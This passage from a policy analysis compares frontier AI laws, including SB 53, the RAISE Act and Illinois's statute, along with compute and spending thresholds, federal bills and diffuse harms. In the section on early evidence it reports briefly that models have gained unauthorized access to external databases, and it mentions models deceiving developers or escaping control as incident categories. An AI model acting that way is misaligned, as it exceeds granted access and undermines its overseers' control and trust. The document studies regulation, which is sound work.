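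A developer could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Bank regulators, for instance, ask whether firms are under common control. Few companies can claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would probably be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that smaller firms may build dangerous models. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough. They argue that those rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks, but they admit they have no very good answer for the less advanced models. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international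 cooperation. They do support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which resembles the societal adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues proposed.

This concession matters because other developers have recently been only months behind the leading three. A spending trigger corrects for the weakening link between compute and capability, but it does not stop capabilities from spreading.

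### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked experts for advice. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and compared four kinds, based on features of the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used in training (such as compute), features of the finished model (such as test results) and the model's impact (such as its number of users). For each kind, it considered how early a developer could know whether it was covered, how easy the measurement was, and whether outsiders could check it.

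Bommasani and colleagues favored compute among the measures of cost but thought it worked best combined with others. They were skeptical of measures based on general features of the developer, which puts them at odds with Ball and Ramakrishnan. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a company's headcount is a much worse guide to what it can build than its research budget. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to adjust the threshold and to replace a measure that had stopped working.

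### Three states, one definition

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

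The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
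|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Addressee | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same | Same |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Publish a basic report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Same report; 72 hours for incidents | Same report; 72 hours for incidents |
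| Added duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the oversight costs | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, fees and an independent audit |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
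| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

The three laws rely on disclosure, and none prohibits the release of a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, so would the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

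The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the EU can fine model providers up to 3 percent of revenue. A developer that ignored these laws would probably lose more from the publicity than from the fine.

New York assigned oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles the registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, but their registry would have recorded each model's compute and test results, while New York registers companies and asks for their owners and contacts. The requirement is not a license, because the state does not have to approve the statement.

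Illinois added a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety for these frameworks, so a company could pass more easily by promising less.

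### How SB 53 combines the company and the model

SB 53 combines a test based on the model with one based on the developer. It covers any developer that "has trained" a single model with more than 10^26 operations, and it sets no date at which that status expires. Covered developers with high revenue have additional duties.

Some of those duties concern the company. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer governs itself, protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and manages the risks of using its models internally. Every three months, the developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use. Other duties apply to each frontier model. Before or at release, a developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and a large developer must also publish its risk assessments and the extent to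 which outside evaluators were involved.

The law therefore covers some dangers that a model's own properties don't explain. It addresses internal use and tampering by insiders, but its framework requirement doesn't mention the theft of a valuable training method. California's legislature also left the hardest definition to the companies. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new report.

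SB 53 also places fewer duties on some well-funded startups because it defines large developers by revenue rather than spending. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion from investors, spends most of it on training and has nothing to sell yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover it fully. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The main legal pressure on it would come from its employees' right to sue over retaliation against whistleblowers.

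### A leading model below the threshold

Most of SB 53's duties refer to "frontier models", so they do not automatically extend to everything a covered company builds. The table shows how the text in AGORA applies to a large developer that has already trained one model above 10^26 operations and now releases a more capable one trained below that threshold.

| Duty | Earlier model, above 10^26 | New model, below 10^26 |
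|---|---|---|
| Apply the safety framework | Required | Not required |
| Publish a report at release | Required | Not required |
| Report serious incidents | Required | Encouraged |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Required | Not required |
| Protect whistleblowers who report a catastrophic risk | Required | Required |

The law's whistleblower chapter is the exception because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model. An employee could therefore be legally protected for disclosing a danger that the company had no duty to report. This protection would not apply if the developer had never trained a model above the threshold.

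Kaplan's disclosure makes this a practical problem. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 covers the company but requires no reports on most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Developers may publish such reports anyway, as the leading ones did before any law required them. But relying on voluntary publication for some of the best models falls short of what the law's sponsors intended.

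SB 53 narrows the gap slightly by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not covered. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of training on the same model would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. But a successor trained from scratch would start again at zero. The definition also doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns.

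California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, any updates needed to keep "frontier model" referring to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those were among the main advantages of using compute in 2023, so the department may find it hard to recommend a measure of capability instead. A lower compute threshold or a spending test would meet the criteria more easily. The legislature would have to enact any changes.

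South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies its safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government set that threshold by decree and can change it without a new law. Until it does, a leading model trained with less compute can fall outside those duties.

### Early evidence from California

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". Illinois's audit partly addresses this objection, but it will not begin until 2028.

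*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, is the most detailed study so far and a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, the report still treats basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One writer has since joined the state office that receives those reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI.

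Ziosi and colleagues also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, but under SB 53's definitions it may not. They note that models have gained unauthorized access to external databases. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Unauthorized access that hurt nobody would count only if something else also happened, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply fully without telling the state about the kind of incident that has already been happening.

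From January 1, 2027, California must produce yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may be unable to tell which companies had problems. New York must start summarizing incidents in 2028, and Illinois's first summary is due by January 1, 2029. For now, there is better evidence that these laws have spread than that they have changed what developers do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which could make the three states' rules a national standard in practice.

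### Washington returns to the single release

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but in 2026 it took a growing interest in individual models before their release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out licensing, so a review depends on the developer's cooperation. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford suggest that the licensing in the MONITOR Act would only formalize current practice. If so, officials have more influence over releases than the order formally gives them.

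Even if officials have no legal power to block a release, a company that sells to federal agencies or needs federal approval for exports has good reasons to wait for an answer when they ask to see a model first. But an informal process gives developers and the public less protection than a statute could, because it need not specify what a developer has to show or allow a court to review a refusal, as a licensing law normally would.

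A voluntary review can avoid the gap in California's SB 53, because officials can ask to see a leading developer's next model however much compute was used to train it. Mandatory rules have to define which models they cover, and some bills use the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 training operations. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would require tests only for systems above that threshold. As written, the bill could miss an efficient leading model, just as SB 53 does. ARI favors a test that requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs, which would be narrower still.

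Congress also has proposals that resemble the Illinois law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would require an independent third-party assessment, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The center contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which it says relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products comply. However, the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models.

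Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for frontier AI in the fall. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law must override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the state laws. For example, a federal version of SB 53 that overrode the Illinois law would remove the only mandatory yearly audit among the three states.

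The president can also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown an appetite for strict rules, but the administration prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The most likely law is therefore one the administration can accept, which makes disclosure and testing requirements more likely than licensing. However, the administration's own practice may be stricter than its stated policy.

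### Harms that no change of unit reaches

All three state laws limit "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. If chatbots from several companies gradually put hundreds of local newspapers out of business, the definition would not cover the harm, even if losses exceeded $1 billion, because no single incident caused it.

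Regulating companies instead of models widens the range of activities that a regulator examines, but not necessarily the range of harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, since an attack on it could cause failures across the economy, but that damage would still spread from one company's product. Entity-based regulation could help with diffuse harm if it required companies to share figures on how people use all their products, though a regulator would still have to combine those figures. A review before release is even less suited to addressing diffuse harm, because the harm depends on use that has not happened yet.

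The alternative is to regulate the industries that use AI. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in those industries is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone. Such rules can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that under Texas's HB 1709, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Sector regulators can also deal only with effects inside their own sectors, and a general loss of trust in public information does not fall within any one sector.
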